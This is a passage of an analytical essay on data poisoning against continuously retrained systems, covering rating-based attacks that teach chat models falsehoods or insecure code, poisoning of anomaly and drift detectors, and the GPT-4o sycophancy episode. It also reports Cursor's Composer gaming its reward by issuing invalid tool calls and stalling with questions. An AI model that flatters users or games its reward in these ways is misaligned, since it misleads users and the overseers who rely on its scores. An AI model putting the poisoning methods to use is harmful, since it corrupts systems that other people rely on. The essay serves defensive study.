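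Other chatbots do seem to have learned from abuse. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a hobbyist whose bot started making racist remarks a day or two after going live. This is only an anecdote, but the owner had access to the logs and traced the remarks to one particularly hostile user. Months later, the bot still made racist remarks occasionally.

### Ratings that change a chatbot for everyone

Making a chatbot repeat a falsehood matters more if the operator trains on users' ratings of its answers. Developers commonly adjust language models through preference tuning, which makes answers people liked more probable and answers they disliked less probable. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, since revised), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this to teach a model something false.

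Such a user controls the prompt and the rating but can't write the answer. In the attack, the user therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and rates the answer highly only if the model chose the false one. A random choice is useful for a mathematical reason. If p is the chance that the model gives the false answer, the attacker gets something to praise in a fraction p of attempts. In a simple model with two possible answers, each such rating then shifts the model's preference in proportion to 1 − p, because a model that is already nearly certain has little left to learn. The expected effect of an attempt is proportional to

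p × (1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, at 0.25, and is only about 0.01 when p = 0.01. When Hillel and colleagues tried the request on GPT-5, it gave the false statement 43 per cent of the time, close to the ideal. They did not retrain GPT-5, so the result shows only that a strong model will comply with the first step.

They ran the rest of the attack on small open models, mainly Zephyr-7B-beta, in a simulation of a service that learns from ratings. A typical training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection. One falsehood was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. After training, the model chose a false statement about wags over a true one 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. For false financial news the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent, and for code with a security flaw it rose to 53 per cent. The model's score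 on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

A model choosing at random between two options would pick the false one half the time, so at 65 per cent the model had stopped rejecting the wag but favoured it only weakly. Open questions are a better guide to what people would see, and the results on those were mixed. The model wrote the flawed code in 60 per cent of its solutions. But on wags and financial news it went back to its earlier answers, even with 2,000 false ratings in a set of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16 per cent of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing careless code, than to make it assert a new fact.

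The training method also matters. These results come from KTO, which trains on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11 per cent over the original model on two-choice questions, and false content in 5 per cent of open answers. This looks much weaker than the effect with KTO, though they call the two comparable.

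Their most worrying claim is that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. They suggest this happens because the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other things and don't counteract them. If this holds on large services, millions of honest users would be little protection. The effect is probably strongest for obscure subjects. Many people on a real service would ask about a stock market crash and rate the answers, but hardly anyone would ask about wags. Fake reviews likewise had more effect on products with few real reviews.

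*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between what a model prefers and what it writes. The attacker could change the training data directly, which an ordinary user can't do, and tried to make two models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. With 10 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned, both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs. On new prompts, however, one model gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted 30 per cent of the time and the other only 7 per cent.

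A possible reason, which the paper also gives, is that DPO rewards the *relative* probability of two answers. Suppose a model gives a true answer with probability 0.2 and a particular false one with probability 0.0001. If training lowers the true answer's probability to 0.0001 and raises the false one's to 0.0002, the false answer is now twice as likely as the true one, but the model still almost never writes it.

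*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that false preferences affect a model less directly and less predictably than false numerical rewards would. It cites earlier theoretical work in which an attacker may need to add many false preferences. By contrast, *DPOison-VL* (2026) found that an attack on a model for images and text, with 8 per cent of the data poisoned, remained effective through five passes of training. But every pass used poisoned data, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would survive later updates on honest ratings.

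### What honest ratings did to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of user ratings biasing a major chatbot was an accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that first explanation, OpenAI attributed the systematic skew in the model's outputs to too much focus on short-term feedback.

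OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

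Changing the weight given to each training signal can push a model towards flattery even if users' ratings stay the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.78 to 0.63. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70.

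User approval then influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the small group of users who had tried the model in advance and liked it. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

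The case shows that ratings can shift a leading chatbot's behaviour, and that tests before release can miss the same faults that the ratings miss. It is much weaker evidence of how many accounts an attacker would need, because here a very large number of honest people gave ratings that leaned the same way. OpenAI also hasn't separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included using fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. In an early assessment, it said only that each change "may have played a part".

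### Assistants that retrain on live feedback

An assistant's exposure depends partly on how often its developer trains on feedback and how it tests updates before release. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each went through automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks and a comparison with the old version among a small number of users. After the April failure, OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

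The coding company Cursor works much faster, completing a training cycle in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its programming assistant, Composer, on the way people respond to it. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if they show no serious decline. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent.

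Cursor has not reported any attack on this loop, but its model, Composer, has learned to exploit flaws in it. At first, Cursor left out of training any examples in which Composer called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a low reward. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and corrected the reward in both cases.

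Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to hide, because they have work to do and will object when the assistant doesn't help. This is a fair point about faults users can see, but it's less convincing for the flawed code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, which works but skips a security check. An honest programmer in a hurry might keep that code, and Cursor's system would then count the edit as a success.

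The amount of data in each cycle should make it hard for a lone attacker to have much effect. Someone who generated a million tokens in a cycle of two billion would supply 0.05 per cent of the data, and Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make any progress. This protection depends on the attacker's share of the data being small, but Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that the absolute number of false examples may matter more. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and kinds of work. These would learn from far fewer people, so each account would have more influence.

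## Why learning from a stream gives the attacker more chances

Against a continuously retrained model, an attacker can add some false data, wait for the next version, see how its outputs have changed and decide what to add next. Most of the experiments described so far don't test this, because the attacker prepares the false data in advance and the experiment ends once the model is trained. In the tests on YouTube, the recommendation lists changed one to two days after the fake visits, so an attacker could have adjusted the false data several times in three weeks. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would allow more adjustments, and so would ByteDance's Monolith, which updates its serving machines about once a minute.

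A stream also makes the attacker's job harder in some ways, because they have to act before they know what honest users will do next, and the honest data may soon undo their work.

### A running average under attack

Suppose a system stores a single number and updates it after every item:

new = old + 0.01 × (item − old)

One example is a running average that favours recent data. Each new item starts with a weight of 1 per cent, which shrinks by 1 per cent whenever another item arrives. Every honest item is 0, so the average starts at 0. An attacker then supplies 5 per cent of the items, each set to 2. The average rises until the false items pull it up as much as the honest ones pull it down, which happens near 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

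After the attack stops, each honest item removes 1 per cent of the remaining shift. Half of the shift is gone after about 69 honest items (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), and 99 per cent after about 460.

An average that gives equal weight to all past data changes much more slowly. The table compares the two for an attack that starts after 10,000 honest items, with false items again making up 5 per cent of the stream.

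| | Running average | Average of all past data |
|---|---|---|
| False items needed to reach 0.05 | 3 or 4, among 69 items | 500, among 10,000 items |
| Honest items needed afterwards to halve that shift | 69 | 20,000 |
| Level if the attack never stops | 0.1 | 0.1, but it takes far longer to get close |

The running average discounts old honest data as fast as old false data, so a few false items can move it. The full archive is much harder to move once it is large, but it also recovers much more slowly. If it held just 100 honest items at the start, 5 false items among the next 100 would take it to 0.05. A new product with few reviews is similarly vulnerable.

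### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the attacker's task with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. At each step, the attacker observes the state, which consists of the model's current parameters θₜ and the honest item zₜ that has just arrived. The attacker then takes an action, which is to pass on an altered item aₜ in place of zₜ, and incurs a numerical penalty, called a cost. The model updates to θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ), and the next honest item arrives.

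The cost of each step, called the running cost, has two parts:

g = λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker altered the item)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the effort or risk of altering data. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of γᵗ × gₜ over all steps, where γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less.

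An attacker who knew the probability of each future item could, in principle, work out the best action for every state. A real attacker has to estimate those probabilities from the items seen so far. They use those items to simulate a possible future and plan a series of alterations, but carry out only the first. When the next real item arrives, they update the estimate and plan again, which keeps them from committing to a bad forecast. Engineers call this method model predictive control and use it in cars, aircraft and oil refining.

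Zhang, Zhu and Lessard tested the idea in simulation. In the first test, the model tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the model started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push it outwards to −3 and +3. Each attacker received a total score over 500 items, with lower scores being better for the attacker. Doing nothing scored 3,643, and an attacker who knew the entire future stream scored 1,256. The replanning attacker, who did not know the future, scored 1,265, which is less than 1 per cent higher. Another attacker, who used reinforcement learning to learn a fixed policy, scored 1,267.

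A greedy attacker, who optimised each step separately, managed only 3,372. The running average helps explain this result. A false item 1 above the average moves it by only 0.01 at first, but most of that shift carries over from each step to the next. Added up over time, the effect is 100 times as large as the immediate one. A greedy attacker ignores the later benefits, so a large alteration rarely seems worthwhile. The attackers who planned ahead made large alterations early, then smaller ones to keep the model near the goal.

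The pattern was similar in ten tests on real datasets, each with a stream of 300 items. In the seven tests where the replanning attacker could plan 80 steps ahead, it matched the attacker who knew the future. In the other three, it could plan only 20 steps ahead because computing time was limited, and the reinforcement-learning attacker did better. The greedy attacker did little better than no attack in all ten tests.

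The paper also proves a limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution of the data. The extra cost is at most

γ × C × ε / (1 − γ)²

where C is the highest possible cost of one step and ε is the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. If the stream draws repeatedly from a fixed set of items, the guaranteed limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the attacker observes n items, so four times as much data halves it.

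This guarantee is very loose. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the total cost cannot exceed 100 × C, whereas the bound is about 9,900 × C × ε. The bound is therefore informative to the attacker only if ε is below about 0.01. For a stream with just 100 different items, the paper's formula requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee such a small ε with 95 per cent confidence. In the tests on real data, 1,000 observations were enough for nearly optimal attacks, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

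The attacker in these experiments is much more powerful than someone with an account. They can alter every item, including those from honest users, and see the model's exact parameters. The reinforcement-learning version doesn't need the update formula, but its policy still takes the parameters as an input. The honest data also come from a distribution that never changes. The results show that an attacker with this much access hardly needs to know which data will arrive later, but they don't show how well a customer with a few fake profiles could do.

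### Timing and strength

The order of the data matters in a stream, so an attacker who can alter only some items has to choose when to act. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied this choice with streams of 400 labelled items, including emails and pictures of digits and shoes. The target was a linear classifier that was more than 90 per cent accurate without an attack. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and tried to reduce the accuracy of only the final model in one version of the attack, and of every model along the way in the other.

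The best timing depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each item moves the model. Wang and Chaudhuri compared a constant rate with one that fell slowly to a twentieth of its starting value by the end of the stream and one that fell quickly to a four-hundredth.

| Learning rate | Best time to harm the final model | Best time to harm every model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or falling slowly | Near the end | Near the start, or spread out |
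| Falling quickly | Near the start | Near the start |

With a constant learning rate, later clean items overwrite early damage, so an attacker who cares only about the final model does best to wait. If the rate falls quickly, the first items shape the model and later ones can hardly correct it. The attacks were also most effective when the rate fell quickly. In both cases, the best attacks that took account of the order of items did more damage than a standard attack that ignored it or simply reversing labels.

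These attacks altered a large share of the data. When Wang and Chaudhuri recorded where the attacker would place a single unbroken run of altered items, the run covered 40 of 400 images or 80 of 400 emails. Their accuracy results are therefore weak evidence about a spammer who supplies a tiny share of a large filter's data. The timing pattern may apply more widely, since it follows from how quickly older data loses its influence on the model.

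Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, examined what happens when an attack never stops. In their "teacher-student" analysis, one model (the teacher) supplies correct labels and another (the student) learns from them. The attacker intercepts each label and moves it part of the way towards a false one. Larger changes cost the attacker more, and a number C sets the price. For a linear student that learns from very large batches, they prove that the best attack moves the student a fraction

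d = 1 / (1 + C)

of the way from the correct model to the attacker's.

Suppose the attacker wants the student to give the opposite of every correct yes-or-no answer. As C falls below 1, the student's accuracy drops suddenly from 100 per cent to 0. When the student has moved 49 per cent of the way to the attacker's target, its outputs are only 2 per cent of their correct size, but every answer is still correct because the signs are right. At 51 per cent, every sign is wrong. An operator who watched only accuracy would get no warning, although the outputs would shrink before the accuracy fell.

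Margiotta and colleagues attacked four image classifiers, and accuracy also collapsed beyond a critical attack strength. The classifiers ranged from a simple logistic regression to large neural networks with only the last layer retrained, and they distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, or cats from dogs. With small batches, random variation makes the collapse less abrupt.

Smaller batches also helped the attacker. In the linear case with C = 1, the student settled 75 per cent of the way to the attacker's model if it updated after every item, and about 55 per cent if it updated after every ten. The attacker did worse with batches of ten because it had to change all the labels in a batch by the same proportion. If the attacker could change each label separately, the result was 75 per cent for any batch size, so larger batches give little protection against such an attacker.

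Clean data make a bigger difference. When the attacker controls only a fraction ρ of each large batch, the result is approximately d = 1/(1 + C/ρ). If ρ is 5 per cent and C is 1, the student moves less than 5 per cent of the way. To make the student's accuracy collapse at that ρ, C would have to be a twentieth of what would be enough without clean data. The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the clean data, but one who did could compensate by making larger changes.

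Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the future. This seems to contradict Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, but the two papers use different kinds of greedy attacker. The attacker in Margiotta and colleagues' paper multiplies the effect on the next model by a weight, tuned in advance, that stands in for all later effects. In the running-average example, a weight of 100 would do this. An attacker may therefore need only a rough estimate of how long data keeps affecting the model, which takes far less computing than planning many steps ahead.

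### Slow poisoning

Operators often screen new data with the current model. Suppose the running-average system rejects any item more than 1 away from the current average. The attacker can no longer start by sending 2s, but they can send items exactly 1 above the average. Each accepted item raises the average by 0.01, and the range of acceptable values moves up with it. If every item comes from the attacker, the average rises by 1 for every 100 items, without limit. After 200 items, the average is 2 and the system accepts an item of 3, which it would have rejected at the start.

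This is slow poisoning, sometimes called a "boiling frog" attack after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. It works because the filter compares each item to a standard that earlier false items have already shifted.

Honest data can stop it. If 95 per cent of the items are honest zeros, they pull the average back more strongly the further it moves. It stalls at the value m where the two pulls are equal:

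0.05 × 1 = 0.95 × m, so m ≈ 0.053

More time doesn't help the attacker. Without the filter, the attacker could have moved the average to 0.1 with items of 2, or to 10 with items of 200. With the filter, an attacker who supplies a share ν of the items can push the average only to ν/(1 − ν), which is 0.25 if that share is 20 per cent. An attacker who supplies more than half of the items can push the average past 1. The filter then rejects the honest zeros as too distant, so they no longer pull the average back.

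Kloft and Laskov (2012) proved these results for a more general system in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. A centroid detector represents each item as a list of numbers, tracks the centre of the normal data, and flags any item further than a fixed radius from that centre. It updates the centre using only the items it accepts. The running average with a filter is a simple example with a radius of 1.

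When the attacker controls all new data, the number of false items needed to move the centre depends heavily on the detector's memory, as the table shows. The detector that keeps every item starts with 100 honest ones.

| Distance, in radii | Running average | Average of all past data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 170 |
| 2 | 200 | about 640 |
| 5 | 500 | about 14,700 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 2.2 million |

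Keeping all past data makes it impractical to shift a detector far, as Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006, but Kloft and Laskov point out that it also prevents the detector from adapting to real changes. They tried a detector that discarded the most similar old item each time it accepted a new one. The attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of false items, even though this rule might be expected to preserve variety. When each item had many measurements, this detector was even easier to move than the ordinary running average.

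They also tested the theory on ten days of web requests recorded at a German research institute, using 20 known methods of breaking into web servers. An attacker with full control could disguise a break-in as normal after replacing between 2 and 35 per cent of the 250 training requests. When honest requests kept arriving, the attacker had to keep supplying a share of the traffic, ranging from 5.5 per cent for the break-in most similar to normal requests to 15.2 per cent for the least similar. In a simulation of the hardest case, the attack succeeded with 16 per cent of the traffic and failed with 14 per cent, which fits the theory closely.

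A small website might receive that much traffic from one attacker, but Kloft and Laskov argue that sending enough would probably be impractical on a busy one. They assume that the detector starts with clean data and that its radius stays fixed. If the radius also adapted to the accepted data, the attacker could try to enlarge it.

A detector can be vulnerable even if its centre barely moves. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a program that detects unusual traffic on a large computer network. The program uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. It treats variation along those patterns as normal and raises an alarm if too much variation falls outside them.

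Suppose an attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route. In the weeks before, they add smaller, uneven amounts of traffic to that route so that the retrained detector treats variation there as normal. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an operator who retrains the detector every week, after removing anything the previous week's version flagged. This check might catch a sudden increase, but a gradual one can pass it, and each new version then tolerates a little more.

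The 2008 experiments used recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of the floods. Adding an average of 10 per cent more traffic to the links on the route for one week raised this to 24 per cent. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5 per cent each week for three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods. If those increases compound, the route carried about 16 per cent more traffic than normal by the third week. That is more than the one-week attack added, but the slow attack had the advantage that each weekly change was small. The attacker also had to influence only one route, whereas Kloft and Laskov's attacker competed with all the honest requests.

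Slow poisoning works better against some kinds of model than others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) report that an autoencoder-based detector for industrial control systems was robust to poisoning even though it trained online. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings, and the detector signals an attack when the network reproduces new readings badly. Success against a moving average or PCA is therefore weak evidence that slow poisoning would work against a large neural recommender.

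### Does retraining wash the poison out?

Frequent retraining can also give a model some protection, because every update brings honest data that dilute the poison. With the running average, half of the shift disappears after 69 honest items. In Wang and Chaudhuri's timing results, the attacker often waited until near the end because later data would have undone the effect of earlier poisoning.

But frequent retraining doesn't necessarily make a system forget quickly. A recommender that retrains every night on its whole archive learns from the same old false ratings each time. A system that uses only the last 30 days of data drops false ratings after 30 days, whether it retrains hourly or weekly. Fine-tuning on new data alone also makes the effect of old poison fade, but methods that limit catastrophic forgetting, such as LinkedIn's, may preserve it along with users' lasting tastes. Faster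 forgetting also means an attacker needs fewer false items. In the first table, 3 or 4 moved the running average to a level that took 500 in the archive.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (AlignPoison) and Mao and colleagues (IndirectAD) did not follow their attacks through later retrainings. However, the AlignPoison results allow a rough estimate of how fast the effect would fade under full retraining. On industrial products, halving the share of fake histories weakened the attack by only about 30 per cent. If the attacker stopped, honest users would have to double the size of the archive to halve that share. At 5 per cent growth a month, that would take 14 months, so the effect might fade slowly. It could fade faster if many of the new histories showed what real customers view after the trigger item.

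The estimate assumes that honest users behave as they would have without the attack, but a recommender also influences their behaviour. Suppose that honest items in the running average equal k times the current average instead of 0, because the false data have changed what people see and click. When k is 0.9, it takes about 690 honest items to halve the shift instead of 69. When k is 1, the shift stays the same, and above 1 it grows without further help from the attacker. In a real recommender, k could start above 1 while the target is reaching new people, and fall below 1 once most of them have seen it and ignored it. To measure k, researchers would have to stop adding fake profiles and follow the target through several retrainings with users who respond to the recommendations.

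Poison can also last because no honest data arrive to correct it. The 69 honest items in the example all concern the same quantity. A popular film may collect that many ratings in minutes, but an obscure book may take years. New data about other books will help little unless the model treats those books as similar to the obscure one.

Even fast forgetting may not protect against an attacker who needs the model to be wrong only briefly. If the running average receives 10,000 items a day, holding it at 0.1 takes 500 false items a day. This could be expensive for a seller who wants to promote a product all year, and it might attract attention. But a spammer who needs a weakened filter for one hour could build up the shift over the previous hour and then maintain it, using about 40 false items in all. Attackers planning to flood a network have a similar advantage, because they choose the date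 of the attack and can time the poisoning to fit the detector's weekly retraining.

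## False drift, blocked adaptation and hidden drift

Some systems retrain only when a drift detector signals that the data have changed. An attacker can influence when such a system learns, as well as what it learns from. The attacker can trigger a false alarm, so that the model adapts to a change that never happened, or obstruct the model while it adapts to a real change. The attacker can also try to keep a change from raising any alarm, so that an outdated model stays in use.

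### How a detector decides that the data have changed

Many detectors track the model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, updates two numbers after every item: the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation,

s = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of items. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. After a warning, as Korycki and Krawczyk explain, the system saves the incoming items and trains a new model on them in the background. If the drift signal follows, the new model replaces the old one.

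Suppose a spam filter has made 100 errors on 1,000 messages, so p is 0.1 and s is about 0.0095. Then spammers change their wording, and the error rate on new messages rises to 30 per cent. DDM gives a warning after about 50 more messages and signals drift after about 100. The replacement filter has trained on only the 50 or so messages that arrived between the warning and the drift signal.

Other detectors need no labels and compare two windows of data, such as the latest 100 items and the 100 before them. Suppose 50 of the 100 older visits to a site came from phones and 70 of the 100 newer ones did. To judge whether this could be chance, the detector can shuffle the 200 visits between the windows many times and count how often the difference is at least as large. In this example, that would happen in well under 1 per cent of shuffles, so most operators would want an alarm.

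Oda (2026) points out in *What Changed?* that each method fails in its own way. Detectors that track errors can raise an alarm when only P(x) has changed, for instance because more hard cases are arriving, and the system then retrains even though P(y|x) is the same. Detectors that compare only inputs miss any change in P(y|x) that leaves P(x) the same, such as the change in the home buyer's interests. Error tracking is nevertheless popular. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which uses "concept drift" for any change in distribution, reviews 15 detectors that depend on the model's performance.

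### Raising a false alarm

An attacker could set off the spam filter's alarm when there is no real change. If 22 per cent of incoming messages are false items that the filter always gets wrong, the overall error rate rises to about 30 per cent, and DDM signals drift after about 100 messages, 23 of them false. If the filter had added these messages to its archive, the false ones would have made up 2 per cent of the training data. Because of the alarm, the system instead replaces the filter with one trained on the latest 50 or so messages, of which 22 per cent are false, so the attacker's share of the training data is about ten times as large. A system that keeps its archive when it retrains would avoid most of this increase, but would be slower to follow a real change.

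Korycki and Krawczyk divide such attacks by how the false items are related. In an instance-based attack, the items are scattered and independent, such as real messages with their labels reversed. In a concept-based attack, they form a coherent pattern, as when hundreds of accounts all mark one bank's newsletters as spam. This pattern looks much more like a real change, so filters for outliers and noise won't remove it, but the attacker has to know more about the real data to create it. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, instance-based attacks impair adaptation to real changes but don't cause false alarms, whereas concept-based attacks can do both.

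The claim about scattered items seems too strong. If an attacker started reversing 5 per cent of the labels at random, the spam filter's measured error rate would rise from 10 to 14 per cent, and DDM would signal drift after about 1,150 messages. It would miss the attack only if the labels had been reversed from the beginning, because then the error rate would not rise. The direct evidence is harder to interpret. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested EDDM, a detector that tracks the distance between errors, on data from networks of internet-connected devices. With noise added at a poisoning rate of 40 per cent, EDDM signalled drift 24 times in one model, but only one of those alarms coincided with an altered sample. Chance alone would produce more matches if the altered samples were spread evenly, so it is unclear what set off the other alarms.

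A false alarm wastes the operator's computing time and reduces accuracy, and in some cases an attacker may only want to waste that time. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of two competitors who analyse the same stream, where one gains if the other's system keeps stopping to adapt.

Repeated false alarms could also help an attacker who later wants to change the data unnoticed, because engineers who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them or switch them off. Ordinary detectors already raise many false alarms. One that checks 20 features a day, with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm on each check, will produce about six a month. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods on a dataset of personal incomes and found that the population stability index (PSI), a widely used measure, gave frequent false alarms when a batch held fewer than about 200 items.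 A stricter threshold reduced the false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift. Nobody seems to have tested whether attackers could deliberately trigger enough false alarms to make a team ignore them, though it would take little skill.

### Obstructing adaptation to a real change

An attacker can slow a model's adaptation to real change. Suppose the model uses the running average from the previous section and changes its decision once the average passes 0.5. If the honest items have always been 0 and suddenly become 1, the attacker can delay the new decision by continuing to supply 0s.

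| Attacker's share of new items | Items until the decision changes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69 |
| 20% | 98 |
| 40% | 179 |
| 50% | Never |

The attacker needs to supply a large share of the new data, but only of the items relevant to the point under attack. If ten people search for a term in a day, the attacker can supply half of that day's data on the term with ten false searches.

An attacker can also use up the time of the experts who supply correct labels. Many security systems ask an expert to label only the items that look new, and an attacker can design false items to look new. Suppose an expert can label 100 items a day and the system finds 50 that reflect a real change. If an attacker adds 200 false items that look new and the system picks 100 of the 250 at random, the expert will label only about 20 of the real ones. The attack works even if the expert recognises every false item. Expert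 time is scarce in practice. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) estimate in *Learn to Adapt* that, with over a million samples of web data a day, labelling just 0.01 per cent of them would take eight hours of continuous work.

A real upheaval is a good moment for these attacks because the operator expects alarms, recent data matter more than usual, and there is little history to judge those data against. Good evidence shows that attackers exploit upheavals, but it concerns fraud against people, not the poisoning of models. In *Scam Pandemic*, Bitaab, Cho and colleagues (2021) studied phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into revealing passwords, during the first months of Covid-19. Using traffic data from a large financial company, they found that about 2.2 times as many people fell victim in March 2020 as in February, and 1.7 times as many in April. Registrations of virus-related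 web addresses rose from about 155 a day to 7,453. The phishing sites that reached one major blacklist were added an average of 3.6 days after registration.

Most of the phishing in Bitaab and colleagues' data did not mention the pandemic, and the number of reported phishing sites hardly changed. The attackers seem to have gained mainly because people were frightened and spent more time online. An attacker can exploit this change in victims' behaviour without touching any model.

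Gmail's machine-learning filters apparently remained effective during the pandemic. Google's *Protecting businesses against cyber threats during COVID-19 and beyond* reports 18 million phishing and malware emails and over 240 million spam messages a day related to the virus. It says the company's models had "evolved to understand and filter these threats" and still blocked more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Findings on COVID-19 and online security threats* repeats the daily figures and notes that hackers often treat crises as an opportunity. If the 99.9 per cent rate also held for the virus-related messages, up to 18,000 phishing and malware emails a day would still have got through. Google doesn't report how quickly the filters adapted, or whether anyone tried to manipulate them during that time.

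### A detector built to resist poisoning

The detector that Korycki and Krawczyk developed learns what the stream normally looks like, instead of applying a fixed threshold to the error rate. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each item and its label and then tries to reconstruct both. The reconstruction error of one item is

R = √( Σ (feature − reconstructed feature)² + Σ (label − reconstructed label)² )

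The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 items and fits a line through the recent averages to find the trend. A statistical test then checks whether the trend at one batch helps predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

The detector's network learns from the stream, so it can itself be poisoned. To limit this, the network reduces the influence of items with extreme errors when it updates, and it switches off any input whose values look more like noise than normal data.

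Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 streams of between one million and 9.6 million items. Half of the streams were artificial, and the rest came from fields such as particle physics and network security. They simulated scattered poison by mislabelling 5 to 25 per cent of the items, and coherent poison by inserting 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items each. They paired every detector with the same type of classifier and judged each detector by how accurate its classifier remained.

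The paper's formula defines the robustness score as the share of accuracy *lost*, but the paper treats higher scores as better, and its results make sense only if the score is the share of accuracy *kept*. Read that way, among the five existing detectors in the comparison, WSTD had the best average score over the 12 streams and EDDM had the worst.

| Detector | Wrong labels | False concepts | Wrong labels, few items labelled | False concepts, few items labelled |
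|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| WSTD | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Robust detector | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

In the last two columns, the system had labels for only 5 to 30 per cent of the items. The robust detector came first on every stream in all four tests. Against false concepts, both protections raised the average score, from 0.35 with neither to 0.48 with reduced influence for extreme items, 0.60 with the switches and 0.70 with both.

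The coherent attacks did more damage with far less data. A hundred false concepts total 25,000 items, 2.5 per cent of the shortest streams and about 0.3 per cent of the longest, whereas the scattered attacks altered up to 25 per cent. With the five existing detectors, the classifier eventually did worse than random guessing. This is surprisingly bad, because the false concepts in the longest stream would have been about 96,000 items apart on average, which should have left the classifier plenty of genuine data to recover with. Korycki and Krawczyk don't explain why it failed to recover.

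They also infer from the classifier's continued accuracy that the detector tells real drift from false drift. Counting how many real changes it signalled and how many false ones it ignored would have been a more direct test, but they didn't do this. The simulated attacker didn't know about the new detector or adjust to it. If false items have exactly the distribution that a real change would produce, no such method can tell the difference from the data alone. The detector therefore depends on attackers being unable or unwilling to imitate a change that well.

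### Drift that attackers cause by probing

In the attacks above, the false items suggest a change that isn't real, and the model should ignore them. Attackers can also cause a real change that the model should learn from. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) considers attackers who send test items to a classifier, observe which ones it accepts, and send harmful items that resemble those. Harmful items now look different from before, so the data have drifted, and retraining on correctly labelled examples would help.

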